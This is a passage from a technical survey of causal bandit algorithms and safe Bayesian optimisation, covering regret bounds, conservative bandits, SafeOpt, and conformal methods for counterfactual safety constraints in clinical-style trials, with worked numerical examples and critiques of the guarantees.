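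A widely used algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), calculates the highest plausible average for each action given the data, then picks the action with the highest figure. If an action ranks first only because the learner has rarely tried it, trying it more soon lowers its figure. With K actions and T rounds, UCB's worst-case regret grows like √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better without further assumptions. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) gives the standard example, in which one action succeeds with probability ½ + ε and all the others with probability ½. If ε is about √(K/T), the learner can't reliably find the better action in T rounds, so it loses ε in most of them, for a total of about √(KT).

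When the actions are interventions on several variables, K can be enormous. With 20 yes-or-no variables, a learner can leave each one alone or set it to either value, which gives 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion.

### What a known graph saves

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) uses the example of a farmer who can control one factor at a time, such as temperature, soil nutrients or moisture. Suppose she has 50 such factors, each high or low, and 1,000 trial fields. If she divided the fields evenly among the 100 possible interventions, she would have ten fields for each. Instead, she can leave 500 fields alone. If every factor is naturally high half the time, she sees each setting in about 250 of them. She can use the other 500 fields to try any settings that rarely occur naturally.

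This works because she knows from the graph that the factors are independent causes of the yield, so the expected yield is the same whether she observes a value or sets it. With N factors and T trials, her final choice falls short of the best by about √(m/T), while methods that ignore the graph fall short by about √(N/T). The number m measures how many settings are too rare to learn about by watching. It ranges from 2, when every factor is balanced, to N, when none varies. With 50 balanced factors, using the graph makes the shortfall about five times smaller. This shortfall, called simple regret, does not include crops lost during the trials.

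*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) considers a learner that faces hidden confounders. In its example, unrecorded factors influence both which of two slot machines a player picks and whether the player wins. Suppose, with simplified numbers, that half the players are inclined to pick each machine, and that players win 20% of the time on the machine they are inclined to pick and 40% on the other. If machines are assigned at random, players win 30% of the time on each. An ordinary learner therefore cannot tell the machines apart, although playing against one's inclination would win 40% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a standard bandit algorithm has linear regret in this setting.

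The remedy is to find out which action the player is inclined to take, and then choose the action with the best average result among players with that inclination. Similarly, before assigning a treatment, a hospital could record which one the doctor would have chosen. This would let it use knowledge that doctors have but don't record, which an ordinary trial ignores.

Confounded records can also reduce the number of trials needed. For example, Manski's bounds may imply that at most 40% of patients would recover if everyone took a certain drug. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version of UCB that caps each action's upper estimate at such a bound. If another treatment's true recovery rate is above 40%, the regret from trying this drug stays below a constant, while under ordinary UCB it can grow with log T.

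### Finding the cause of the reward in a tree

*Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) removed the assumption that the learner knows the graph. The learner still starts with the graph's Markov equivalence class, which it has to estimate from plenty of observational data. In the simplest case, the graph is a tree in which each variable has at most one direct cause, and a single unknown variable directly affects the reward.

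The algorithm searches for that variable by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. It picks a central variable, one whose branches each contain at most half of the remaining candidates. It then sets this variable to each of its values many times and checks whether the average reward changes. If the reward doesn't change, the algorithm drops the variable and everything downstream of it. If the reward changes, the algorithm keeps only the part of the tree that starts at that variable, and tests the variable's children to see which branch leads to the reward. With 1,000 variables, each of the two stages of the search takes about ten steps. The algorithm then runs UCB on the values of the variable it has found.

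With n variables that each take ℓ values, the regret is about √(ℓT) plus the regret from the search, which grows only with (log n)². A method that ignores the structure has regret of about √(nℓT). Lu and colleagues extend the result to forests and to a wider class of graphs in which the search can still halve the number of candidates.

The proof assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that effects are not too weak. Every arrow must change some probability by more than ε, and an intervention on any variable upstream of the reward must be able to change the average reward by at least Δ. Lu and colleagues prove that dropping either condition makes the worst-case regret again of order √(nℓT). Minimum effect sizes therefore play the same role here as strong faithfulness did in learning graphs from observational data.

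The search can also take many interventions. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables with at most three neighbours each, Δ = ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula allows about four million before the search ends. If each intervention could lose a full unit of reward, the guarantee becomes better than UCB's usual guarantee only after about 17 million rounds.

### Exploiting structure that may be absent

In 2022, Bilodeau, Wang and Roy, in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, asked whether a learner that only suspects a helpful structure exists can benefit if it does and lose nothing if it doesn't. The structure is a variable Z, observed after each action, that makes the action irrelevant to the reward once Z is known. For example, twenty drugs might affect heart attacks only by making cholesterol low or high, so each patient's outcome would tell us about all twenty drugs. If Z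 takes c values, an earlier algorithm called C-UCB has regret of about √(cT) instead of √(KT).

C-UCB can fail badly if a drug affects heart attacks other than by changing cholesterol. Suppose drug A gives 90% of patients low cholesterol, and 60% of those with low cholesterol and 10% of those with high cholesterol avoid a heart attack, or 55% overall. Drug B gives only 10% of patients low cholesterol but also protects the heart directly, so 90% of those with low cholesterol and 55% of those with high cholesterol avoid a heart attack, or 58.5% overall. C-UCB pools patients by cholesterol level, whichever drug they took. Apart from sampling error, its pooled rate is at least 60% for low cholesterol and at most 55% for high cholesterol. It therefore keeps favoring A, which gives more patients low cholesterol but leads to 3.5 more heart attacks per hundred patients than B. Bilodeau and colleagues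 prove that in some environments C-UCB's regret is eventually at least T/120.

Their impossibility theorem applies to any algorithm whose regret is at most a constant times √(KT) in every environment. For each such algorithm, there is an environment with the helpful structure where its regret is still at least another constant times √(KT), even if the learner knows exactly how each action affects Z. A learner therefore cannot have both the best worst-case rate and the full benefit of the structure. The theorem does not rule out getting the benefit by accepting a poorer worst case.

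Their algorithm, HAC-UCB, makes that exchange. After some initial exploration, it follows C-UCB while estimating each action's average outcome in two ways, directly from that action's outcomes and through Z. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, it switches permanently to UCB. The table gives the regret of the three algorithms, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

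| Algorithm | Helpful structure present | No assumption about structure |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | √(KT) | √(KT) |
| C-UCB | √(cT) | up to a fixed share of T |
| HAC-UCB | √(cT) | at most √(Kc) · T^(3/4) |

The C-UCB and HAC-UCB entries for helpful structure require accurate estimates of how each action affects Z. Nobody knows whether the T^(3/4) rate in HAC-UCB's general bound is the best possible. With the constants printed in the theorem, 20 actions and two values of Z, that bound falls below T, the maximum possible regret, only after about 20 trillion rounds. Simulations with 20 actions were more encouraging. HAC-UCB matched C-UCB when the structure was present. When it was absent, HAC-UCB did worse than UCB over 5,000 rounds but avoided C-UCB's linear regret.

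### Hidden confounders and partial discovery

If no variables are hidden and the learner can set several variables at once, setting all the direct causes of the reward to their best values is optimal. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) gives an example in which this is no longer true because of a hidden confounder. U₁ and U₂ are hidden fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. X₁ equals U₁. X₂ is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and U₂ is 1, and the reward is 1 when exactly one of X₂ and U₂ is 1. If the learner sets X₂, the only observed direct cause of the reward, the reward is still a coin flip. If it sets X₁ to 1 and leaves X₂ alone, the two effects of U₂ cancel out and the reward is always 1.

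In 2018, Lee and Bareinboim showed how to list, for a known graph, every set of variables that could be best to intervene on. Elahi and colleagues work out how much of an unknown graph a learner must discover to get this list right. The learner needs the arrows among the variables upstream of the reward, and every hidden confounder between the reward and one of those variables. If it misses one of these confounders, its list omits a set that is optimal in some model with that graph, and its regret in that model grows linearly. Confounders between two upstream variables matter only in some positions, which the paper characterises exactly. With ten upstream variables, the learner has to test between 10 and 55 pairs for hidden confounders, depending on the graph.

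The algorithm first makes random interventions to learn this part of the graph. To test whether two variables share a hidden cause, it holds their other direct causes fixed and checks whether one variable behaves differently when the other is set to a value than when it is only observed at that value. If it does, they share a hidden cause. The algorithm then runs UCB on the listed interventions. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the list is correct and the regret is at most a fixed amount from the search plus a term that grows with log T. The fixed amount is polynomial in the number of variables, although the list can still grow exponentially.

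Like Lu and colleagues, they assume minimum effect sizes. In their simulations, the smallest difference that a confounder could make was 0.01 and the smallest nonzero probability was 0.05. With these values, the formula for one confounder test gives 3.2 million samples multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The simulations used graphs of 10 to 20 variables and ran for around 100 million rounds. Learning only the necessary confounders took fewer samples than learning all of them, but the difference shrank as confounders became more common. The paper gives δ as 0.99 for these runs, which would make the guaranteed probability negative. If this isn't a misprint, the simulations illustrate the reduction in samples but have no guarantee.

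### Whether to learn the graph at all

*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) argues that identifying even just the direct causes of the reward can be a mistake. The learner can set up to m of n variables, each with ℓ possible values. The reward has k direct causes, and there are no hidden variables.

In the main example, m equals k and every variable is 0 unless an intervention changes it. Setting the k true causes to 1 also turns all the other variables to 1 and gives a reward of 1, while every other action gives 0. Taking the best action therefore doesn't reveal which variables matter, because all of them are then 1. To find out, the learner has to try actions that give no reward. By the theorem, if a method's probability of naming the wrong causes falls as fast as exp(−T^α), its worst-case regret is at least of order T^α.

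The conflict is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With α = ½ and 10,000 rounds, the error probability would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰, while T^α is only 100. So the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that is practically certain of the causes and still has the usual √T regret. Shahverdikondori and colleagues also say the example is deliberately extreme, and the conflict would probably be weaker if the variables sometimes changed on their own.

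The stronger evidence comes from their lower bound and an algorithm that nearly reaches it. When m is at least k, every learner has worst-case regret of at least the order of

√( T · max{ (ℓ − 1)^k · C(n,k)/C(m,k), ℓ^k } )

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n. The bound applies even if the learner knows k and every arrow among the variables other than the reward. That part of the graph therefore does not improve the worst-case rate.

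The algorithm is given k but not the graph. It draws a random sample of the interventions that set m variables and runs UCB on the sample. One experiment had eight variables with three values each. One variable affected the reward, and the learner could set three at a time. A random intervention includes the right variable with probability 3/8 and gives it the best value with probability 1/3, so one in eight interventions is optimal. For 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a sample size of 37, and the probability that the sample contains no optimal intervention is at most 1%. There are 1,512 interventions on three variables, so plain UCB would use 15% of its rounds to try each of them once.

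The versions tested in the experiments also reused each outcome for every other intervention it matched. In these experiments, their regret was more than 20 times lower than that of plain UCB and of a method that first searches for the direct causes. When the learner can set all n variables, the algorithm's regret rate matches that of a learner who already knew the direct causes. If k is unknown, no algorithm can match the known-k rate for every k, but a variant of the algorithm comes close to the best compromise. If k exceeds m, no algorithm has a better worst-case rate than UCB run over all the interventions that set m variables.

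Elahi and colleagues agree with Shahverdikondori and colleagues that sublinear regret doesn't require learning the whole graph. They differ on whether to learn part of it because their settings differ. Without hidden variables, some intervention on m variables is always optimal, so Shahverdikondori and colleagues can ignore all smaller ones. In the coin-flip example with m = 2, their algorithm would always set both X₁ and X₂, and would earn 0.5 instead of 1 in every round. Their lower bound covers models with arbitrarily weak effects. Elahi and colleagues exclude such models, as do Lu and colleagues, so the bound doesn't contradict the gains that Lu and colleagues prove from graph search.

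### Low regret and lasting harm

Suppose a learner gives 100 patients a treatment with a recovery rate of 0.3 when another treatment has a rate of 0.7. The expected loss is 40 recoveries. If the learner then gives the better treatment to the next million patients, its average regret falls to 0.00004 per patient, but the 40 recoveries are still lost. For a treatment that is worse by 0.4, the standard UCB regret bound over 10,000 patients allows an even larger expected loss of about 186 recoveries.

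Low regret doesn't guarantee baseline safety either. A learner with sublinear regret may do worse than a hospital's present practice for thousands of patients early on. If the hospital keeps its present practice, with a 60% recovery rate when 70% is possible, it has linear regret but never does worse than the baseline. The graph searches are especially risky because they choose interventions to learn about the graph, regardless of what happens to the patients.

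### Staying above a fraction of the baseline

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a limit on losses. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Let μ₀ be the average outcome of the baseline action and α the fraction that the company can afford to lose. The constraint is

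Σₛ₌₁ᵗ μ(aₛ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t for every t up to T

The paper's algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a budget equal to the left side minus the right. For a hospital with a baseline recovery rate of 0.60 and α = 0.1, each patient on the baseline adds 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 to the budget. An untested treatment might cure nobody, so trying it once could use up 0.54, and the hospital must first give nine patients the baseline. As results come in, the algorithm replaces the assumed zero with a lower confidence bound on the treatment's recovery rate. Once that bound exceeds 0.54, further trials no longer reduce the budget. In each round, if this pessimistic estimate of the budget would stay at or above zero, the algorithm takes the action UCB would choose. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

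With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds at every step. The guarantee covers all bandit problems in which average outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and don't change over time, and the noise isn't too heavy-tailed. It requires no causal graph, but the baseline must be an action the learner can always return to.

With K actions besides the baseline, the constraint adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), times a logarithmic factor, to the usual √(KT). With 20 new treatments, K/(αμ₀) is about 333 recoveries, and halving α doubles it. Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid added regret of this order, even if the constraint applies only at the end. A simpler approach is to follow the baseline until the budget could cover all the regret of ordinary UCB, then switch to UCB. This multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 17 here. With 10,000 patients, the hospital would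 give the baseline to roughly the first 7,450, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

By the same arithmetic, this protection would be hard to combine with a graph search. If the hospital could assume nothing about how patients fare during a search of four million interventions, it would need about 36 million baseline patients to offset the search. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) instead bounds the total amount by which a learner breaks its constraints. The learner chooses interventions that would satisfy the constraints if optimistic estimates were correct, so it can break them early on, when it has the least data.

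Even Conservative UCB's constraint allows considerable harm. Over 10,000 patients, the hospital could lose 600 expected recoveries compared with the baseline and still satisfy it. The losses could also come all at once. After 10,000 patients on the baseline, the hospital could still lose all 600, so the constraint would allow it to give the next 1,111 patients a treatment that cures none of them. The algorithm would normally abandon such a treatment much sooner, but the constraint doesn't require this. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the outcomes received instead of their averages, but a long run of good results can still offset later harm. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) prevents this by requiring the expected outcome in every round to reach the chosen fraction of the baseline's.

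## Keeping experiments within a safety limit (from 2015)

Most conservative bandits limit a learner's total loss, so good results can offset later harm. In 2015, Yanan Sui and three co-authors proposed a stricter algorithm called SafeOpt. It tests only actions that earlier results have shown to be safe, and each new result can show that more actions are safe.

### Expanding a safe set

SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting, such as a drug dose or reactor temperature, when each test is expensive. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the next test, and updates it with the new result. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives every untested setting a predicted result and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

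Suppose a clinic wants the dose that lowers blood pressure most, while a safety score q(x), based on kidney function, stays at zero or above. The doctors already know that 50 mg is safe. SafeOpt needs at least one such setting to start from. Say that the model gives the scores at two doses d mg apart a correlation of k = exp(−d²/200), which is 0.92 for 4 mg and 0.61 for 10 mg. If the clinic measures a score of exactly 0.9 at 50 mg, the model predicts 0.9k at a distance of d, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). SafeOpt treats the dose as safe if

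0.9k − β√(1 − k²) ≥ 0

where β is the safety margin in standard deviations. With β = 2, the safe doses run from 45.7 to 54.3 mg. If the clinic then tests 54 mg and measures 0.8, the upper limit rises to about 59 mg.

The algorithm keeps a similar interval for the objective, here the fall in blood pressure. It chooses the next test from the safe doses that could still be the best and those whose results could enlarge the safe set, picking the dose with the most uncertain prediction. At the end it returns the safe dose with the highest lower limit on the objective. A dose far from every tested one has a predicted score near zero and a wide interval, so SafeOpt will usually miss a second safe range on the far side of a wide unsafe one.

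The choice of β depends on an assumption about smoothness. The user must know an upper bound B on the function's "RKHS norm", which is larger for functions that take larger values or change faster. With exact measurements β equals B, but with noisy ones it must be larger. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) restates the resulting theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting, for any safety function whose norm under the chosen correlation formula is at most B.

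The theorem doesn't use a causal graph. The clinic sets the dose itself, so each test measures the score under do(dose) and no hidden confounder can distort it. But only the smoothness assumption lets the clinic infer anything about a dose it hasn't tried.

Nobody can determine B from the data. If the clinic assumes B = 1, it will conclude from its first measurement that every dose up to 57.7 mg is safe. But a function with a norm of 2 can have a value of 0.9 at 50 mg and −0.41 at 57 mg. The clinic could therefore test 57 mg and harm a patient, with no warning that the guarantee didn't apply.

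Engineers were early users of SafeOpt. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to the control settings of small four-rotor aircraft, starting from settings known to be safe and requiring performance to stay above a minimum. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), which builds on SafeOpt, notes that the strong guarantees apply to problems where one decision doesn't change the starting state for the next. Test flights can meet this condition because an engineer can start each one afresh, but drug treatment may not, since a patient's last dose may still be acting when she gets the next.

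### Widening the margin after a violation

Zhang and colleagues drop the smoothness assumption and in return allow a few violations. The user fixes the number of tests T and the highest acceptable violation rate α. After each test, the method updates a counter c:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η(errₜ − a)

Here errₜ is 1 if the test broke the constraint and 0 otherwise, η sets how strongly the counter reacts, and a is an internal target slightly below α. The counter c determines the margin β, which is zero when c is zero or less, grows without limit as c rises towards 1, and is infinite when c is 1 or more. When β is infinite, only the starting safe set still qualifies. This method uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows prediction intervals according to how often they have recently been wrong.

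Take 100 tests, α = 10%, η = 2 and a counter that starts at zero. The formula for the internal target is

a = [Tα − 1 − (1 − c₁)/η] / (T − 1)

which gives 8.6%. A violation on the first test lifts the counter to 1.83. Five tests from the starting set bring it down to 0.97, and the search resumes with a margin of 2.17 standard deviations.

Once the counter reaches 1, the next test comes from the starting set and cannot be a violation, so the counter can never exceed 1 + η(1 − a). Apart from its starting value, the counter is η times the number of violations in excess of the target, so limiting the counter also limits the violations. With the value of a above, the maximum is exactly Tα, or ten violations in 100 tests. This guarantee holds with certainty for any safety function, however jagged, and a poor Gaussian process model of that function only makes the search less efficient.

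The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call assumption-free assumes nothing about the shape of the safety function, but it does require that the starting set is safe and that the user learns at once whether each test broke the constraint. The proof also requires a ≥ 0, and therefore Tα ≥ 1 + (1 − c₁)/η. The theorem can't hold for every α above zero, although it is stated that way. Over 100 tests, a limit of 0.5% allows no violations, and without further assumptions only a search that never leaves the starting set can guarantee that.

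The limit applies to the whole run and only loosely constrains any one stretch of it. In the example, 50 safe tests would take the counter to −8.6, and six violations in a row could then occur before the method returned to the starting set. While the counter is below zero, the method has no safety margin and will test any dose with a predicted score of at least zero.

Noisy measurements make it harder to tell whether a test was safe, so the method counts a test as safe only if its measured score exceeds a threshold above zero. For 25 tests, 90% confidence and normally distributed noise, the threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. With probability at least 90%, the method then counts every true violation and the limit holds. The user has to know how often the noise exceeds a given size, or estimate this from separate noise samples.

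In a simulation with 50 tests and a deliberately wrong correlation formula, SafeOpt's violation rate stayed above 30% for much of the run, although its target was zero. The conformal version stayed within its 30% limit and reached 97.5% of the optimum by the 20th test, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% by the 25th. When the formula was right and B was large enough, SafeOpt had no violations, as its theorem guarantees. Zhang and colleagues also used real film ratings, counting a recommendation as unsafe if the viewer gave it fewer than four stars out of five. The true norm of such a function is unknown, so they set B to 3, and SafeOpt recommended films that viewers disliked. The conformal version kept the share of such films within each limit they tried.

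### Using a causal graph in the search

SafeOpt takes the list of settings as given. A decision-maker who can intervene on several variables also has to choose which ones to set. In *Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization*, Aglietti, Malek and colleagues (2023) use a known causal graph to shorten the list of combinations of variables to consider.

One example concerns prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. The investigator can set aspirin use, statin use and calorie intake, and wants the lowest average PSA with an average body mass index (BMI) below 25. In the records, average BMI is too high. Of the three variables, only calorie intake can bring it down, so every combination that doesn't set calorie intake must break the BMI limit, and the method discards these combinations before the first experiment.

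The method scores each remaining intervention by its expected improvement on the best acceptable result so far, counting only outcomes that satisfy the constraints. In the simplest version, the score is the expected improvement times the probability that the constraints hold. An intervention with an expected improvement of 10 and a 50% chance of satisfying the constraints scores 5, while one with an expected improvement of 4 and a 99% chance scores 3.96. If both set the same number of variables, the method tries the riskier one first.

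The search can therefore break the constraints any number of times. At the end, the method returns the best intervention among those whose measured averages were acceptable. Aglietti and colleagues say nobody has yet established performance guarantees for this scoring rule. In simulations with 100 observational records, the version that makes most use of the graph tried only acceptable interventions in the PSA example, and over 99% of its trials were acceptable in an example about protein signalling in immune cells. With only ten records, it failed to converge in the PSA example.

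A wrong graph can do more damage, because the method may discard the best combination at the outset. Aglietti and colleagues leave unknown graphs to future work. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier method that handles them, Causal Entropy Optimization (Branchini and co-authors, 2023). It keeps a probability for each graph on a list of candidates and averages its predictions over them. It then picks the intervention expected to provide the most information, per unit of cost, about the graph and the best achievable outcome together. It has no safety constraint, so it ranks a harmful experiment highly if that experiment would reveal a lot.

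| Method | Causal graph | Limit on unsafe tests during the search |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | not used | none allowed, with probability 1 − δ, if B and the correlation formula are right |
| Zhang and colleagues | not used | at most a share α of all tests |
| Aglietti and colleagues | must be known | no limit; only the final choice has to look acceptable |
| Causal Entropy Optimization | learned during the search | no limit, and no constraint on the final choice |

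One could combine the last approach with the first two by making information about the graph the objective and handling safety with a separate constraint. The online half of Avery's thesis proposal moves towards this by starting with a method for learning causal models through Bayesian optimisation and adding its two safety restrictions, the safe states and the comparison with a baseline policy. Avery considers such baseline constraints very common in experiments that aim to learn causal structures and mechanisms.

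### Comparing each patient with the care she did not get

The constraints so far concern quantities that someone can measure after the test. A constraint that compares a new treatment with standard care is harder to check, because a patient who gets the new treatment doesn't get the standard one, so their outcome under standard care is never observed. Huang and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2026 and listed counterfactual safety constraints like this as a future direction. In July, *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) proposed a method for handling one.

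Their motivating example is a trial that gives a new blood-pressure treatment to one patient after another. Let Yₜ(x) be the fall in blood pressure that patient t would have under treatment x, and sₜ the treatment she would get under standard care. The constraint is

q(xₜ) = Yₜ(xₜ) − Yₜ(sₜ) + ω ≥ 0

The tolerance ω is the largest shortfall that the researchers accept. They observe Yₜ(xₜ) but never Yₜ(sₜ). Avery and colleagues replace Yₜ(sₜ) with an upper limit Uₜ, which the true value exceeds with probability at most ε. A single best guess would be too low for many patients, so some violations would go unnoticed.

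They get the limit from split conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Divide past records of patients under standard care into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Use the training set to build a predictor of the outcome under standard care. Any kind of predictor will do.
3. For each calibration patient, subtract the predicted outcome from the actual one. The difference is her score.
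4. For a new patient, take her predicted outcome and add one of the highest scores.

With 499 calibration patients and ε = 1%, the method adds the fifth-highest calibration score. The new patient also has a score, which nobody will observe. If she comes from the same population as the calibration patients, her score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lies above the fifth-highest calibration score is 5 in 500, or 1%. This holds even if the predictor is bad, but a bad predictor produces large scores and therefore a high limit. With fewer than 99 calibration patients, there is no finite limit at ε = 1%, and every new treatment would count as a violation.

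Suppose the predictor estimates that a patient's blood pressure would fall by 10 mmHg under standard care, and the fifth-highest score is 14. The upper limit for her fall under standard care is then 10 + 14 = 24. If the new drug lowers her blood pressure by 18 and the tolerance is 3, the estimated constraint is 18 − 24 + 3 = −3, so the method records a violation. If standard care would actually have lowered it by 12, the true value is 18 − 12 + 3 = 9, and the new drug would have been better for her. Most of the method's errors are false alarms like this one. Other researchers use conformal intervals to test whether a treatment harms individuals, whereas this method uses them to guide its search.

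The method feeds the estimated constraint into Zhang and colleagues' counter. When too many recorded violations raise the counter to 1, the method gives the next patient standard care. The constraint then compares standard care with itself, so q equals ω and no violation is possible. Standard care therefore serves the same purpose as SafeOpt's starting safe set.

### The error budget

A true violation can escape notice only if the missing outcome lies above its upper limit. The method therefore has to leave room for such misses when it sets the counter's target. If α is the violation rate that the researchers accept, the counter works with a stricter rate α′:

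α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, α′ is about 4%. It is lower when a constraint has several estimated quantities, because each upper limit has its own chance of failing. With four quantities at 1% each, the total is 4%, and α′ falls to about 1%, or one recorded violation in 100 patients. In the motivating trial, Avery and colleagues set α to 1%, so an ε of 1% would reduce α′ to about zero.

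When the formula subtracts the overlap between recorded violations and missed limits, it treats the two as independent, which the set-up doesn't guarantee. Without independence, the safe choice is α′ = α − ε. This gives exactly 4% and 1% in the two examples, so the correction is tiny.

The number of patients causes a bigger problem. Avery and colleagues use η = 0.2 in their experiments, which they found suitable for about 100 steps. With the counter starting at zero, the internal target is non-negative only if α′ is at least 6%. Their experiments meet this condition because they set α to 10%. The 5% example would not, and five recorded violations could occur before the first fallback, although the budget allows only four. Starting the counter at 0.4 would solve this.

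Avery and colleagues also consider a constraint with two standards of care, where the new treatment must be about as good as the better of the two. The fallback itself can then break the constraint. For example, if a patient would have a fall of 10 mmHg under one standard and 20 mmHg under the other, giving her the first breaks the constraint whenever the tolerance is below 10 mmHg. The algorithm still treats its fallback as safe, so the guarantee holds only if the fallback policy satisfies both comparisons.

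### What the theorem bounds

The paper's proof limits only the share of violations over all T steps, because it relies on the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which limits that share. It doesn't support a guarantee for every step t, which is how the paper's own theorem, P(q(xₜ) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α, reads. After a long safe stretch, the counter is below zero, and the method may give the next patient a treatment that is certain to do worse than standard care. That patient's chance of a violation would be 100%, even though the run as a whole would stay within its limit.

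A weaker statement does follow. Every true violation is either a recorded violation or a missed limit. If the counter's conditions hold, at most a share α′ of the steps are recorded violations, and on average at most a share ε are missed limits. So

E[share of steps with a true violation] ≤ α′ + ε

The printed inequality is thus correct, up to the small correction for independence, for a step drawn at random from the run.

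This statement is about an average over possible runs, so a single run can do worse. All the upper limits in a run depend on the same calibration patients, so an unlucky calibration set affects every step. With 99 calibration patients and ε = 1%, there is about a 5% chance that the limits will miss more than 3% of future patients. A larger calibration set makes this less likely.

The share's denominator includes all T patients, even those who got standard care as a fallback and could not have a violation. If 50 of 100 patients get standard care and five of the others have true violations, the rate is 5% overall but 10% among those who got a new treatment. A patient deciding whether to join the trial would care about both figures.

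### Reweighting and hidden confounders

The ranking argument works only if the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that their order carries no information, and often she isn't. Avery and colleagues give the example of calibration records from Hospital A and a trial at Hospital B, which serves older people. Suppose 20% of patients at A and 60% at B are over 65. The method weights each calibration patient by her age group's share at B divided by its share at A, which is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for older patients and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for younger ones. It then finds the upper limit from the weighted scores.

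Reweighting requires more data. The new patient's unknown score also carries a weight, and if that weight exceeds a share ε of the total, the method cannot set a finite limit. With 99 calibration patients, an older patient at Hospital B would account for about 3% of the total weight, so at ε = 1% the method would record a violation whatever the new treatment did for her. With 499 calibration patients, her share would be 0.6%, and the method could set a finite limit.

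Similar weights apply when the calibration data come from a policy other than standard care. Each record's weight is the probability of its treatment under standard care divided by the probability of that treatment under the policy that produced the data. Like the weights used to evaluate a new policy from logged data, these weights can correct only for recorded traits.

Suppose doctors gave the standard drug to half their patients, mainly those who looked likely to respond poorly, and didn't record that impression. The recorded falls average 10 mmHg, but would average 14 if everyone took the drug. The predictor and the scores both come from these treated patients, so the upper limits for trial patients are about 4 mmHg too low and the true outcome exceeds them more than 1% of the time. More calibration data would not help. If the doctors had favoured good responders, the limits would be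 too high, which is safe but leads to more false alarms.

The theorem assumes "weighted exchangeability", which rules out this case because it requires the weights to be correct. With observational calibration data, the weights can be correct only if there are no hidden confounders.

The assumption is much easier to defend if all the calibration patients got standard care and the trial draws on the same population. The records then contain the outcome the constraint refers to, even if doctors relied on impressions they never wrote down. The hospital would still have to record what each trial patient's doctor would have prescribed, because the predictor uses it as an input.

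When the weights are wrong, the upper limits fail at a rate above ε. Avery and colleagues give a bound on the excess, but it depends on outcomes that are unavailable before the trial, and it takes a lot of computation. They also offer two variants for populations that change during a trial. The first handles a sudden change by pausing to observe the traits of new patients and recompute the weights. The second handles gradual drift by giving older records less weight and treating every second patient with standard care, which keeps the calibration set up to date but halves the number of experiments.

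The method doesn't need a causal graph, because the researchers assign the new treatment, observe its result and compare it with past outcomes under standard care. It does assume that the recorded traits are enough to make the weights correct, and a graph would help check that assumption.

### Chemical reactions, films and wrong weights

Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical-reaction simulator and on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. In both tests they set α = 10% and ε = 1% and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared the method with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no safety constraint, and with an "oracle" version that has access to the missing outcomes.

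In the simulator, the objective was the yield of a reaction, and the constrained outcome was its selectivity minus its yield. Standard care chose a random temperature between 100 and 120 °C and a random pH between 0.7 and 0.9. The simulator can run any setting, so the researchers could check every counterfactual. In the film test, the aim was to recommend less popular films without lowering viewers' ratings much, compared with a policy that picks one of the five most popular films at random. The five test viewers had rated every film this policy might recommend, so their actual ratings could stand in for the missing ones.

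Recorded violations stayed below the 10% limit in both tests, and only a few of them were true violations. The oracle's true violation rate came closer to the limit because it did not need a cautious upper bound. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded the limit. As the researchers raised the tolerance ω, the method fell back on standard care less often and found better settings. The pattern was the same with two standards of care and with calibration data from a different policy.

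The sensitivity analysis used synthetic data. Noisier outcomes and worse predictors left the violation rate below the limit but caused more fallbacks, as the theory predicts. Wrong weights broke the guarantee. The upper limits failed more often as the traits of the calibration and test cases overlapped less, and ignoring a sudden change in the population did the most harm when the change came early. All these shifts were in recorded traits, and none of the tests varied the strength of a hidden confounder, so they don't show how quickly the guarantee would fail in the example of the poor responders.

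Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. A patient who falls 1 mmHg short of the tolerance counts the same as one who falls 40 mmHg short. They suggest the method could control other measures of harm, or several at once, but leave this to future work.

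## Guarantees when the graph is known but the mechanisms are not (from 2020)

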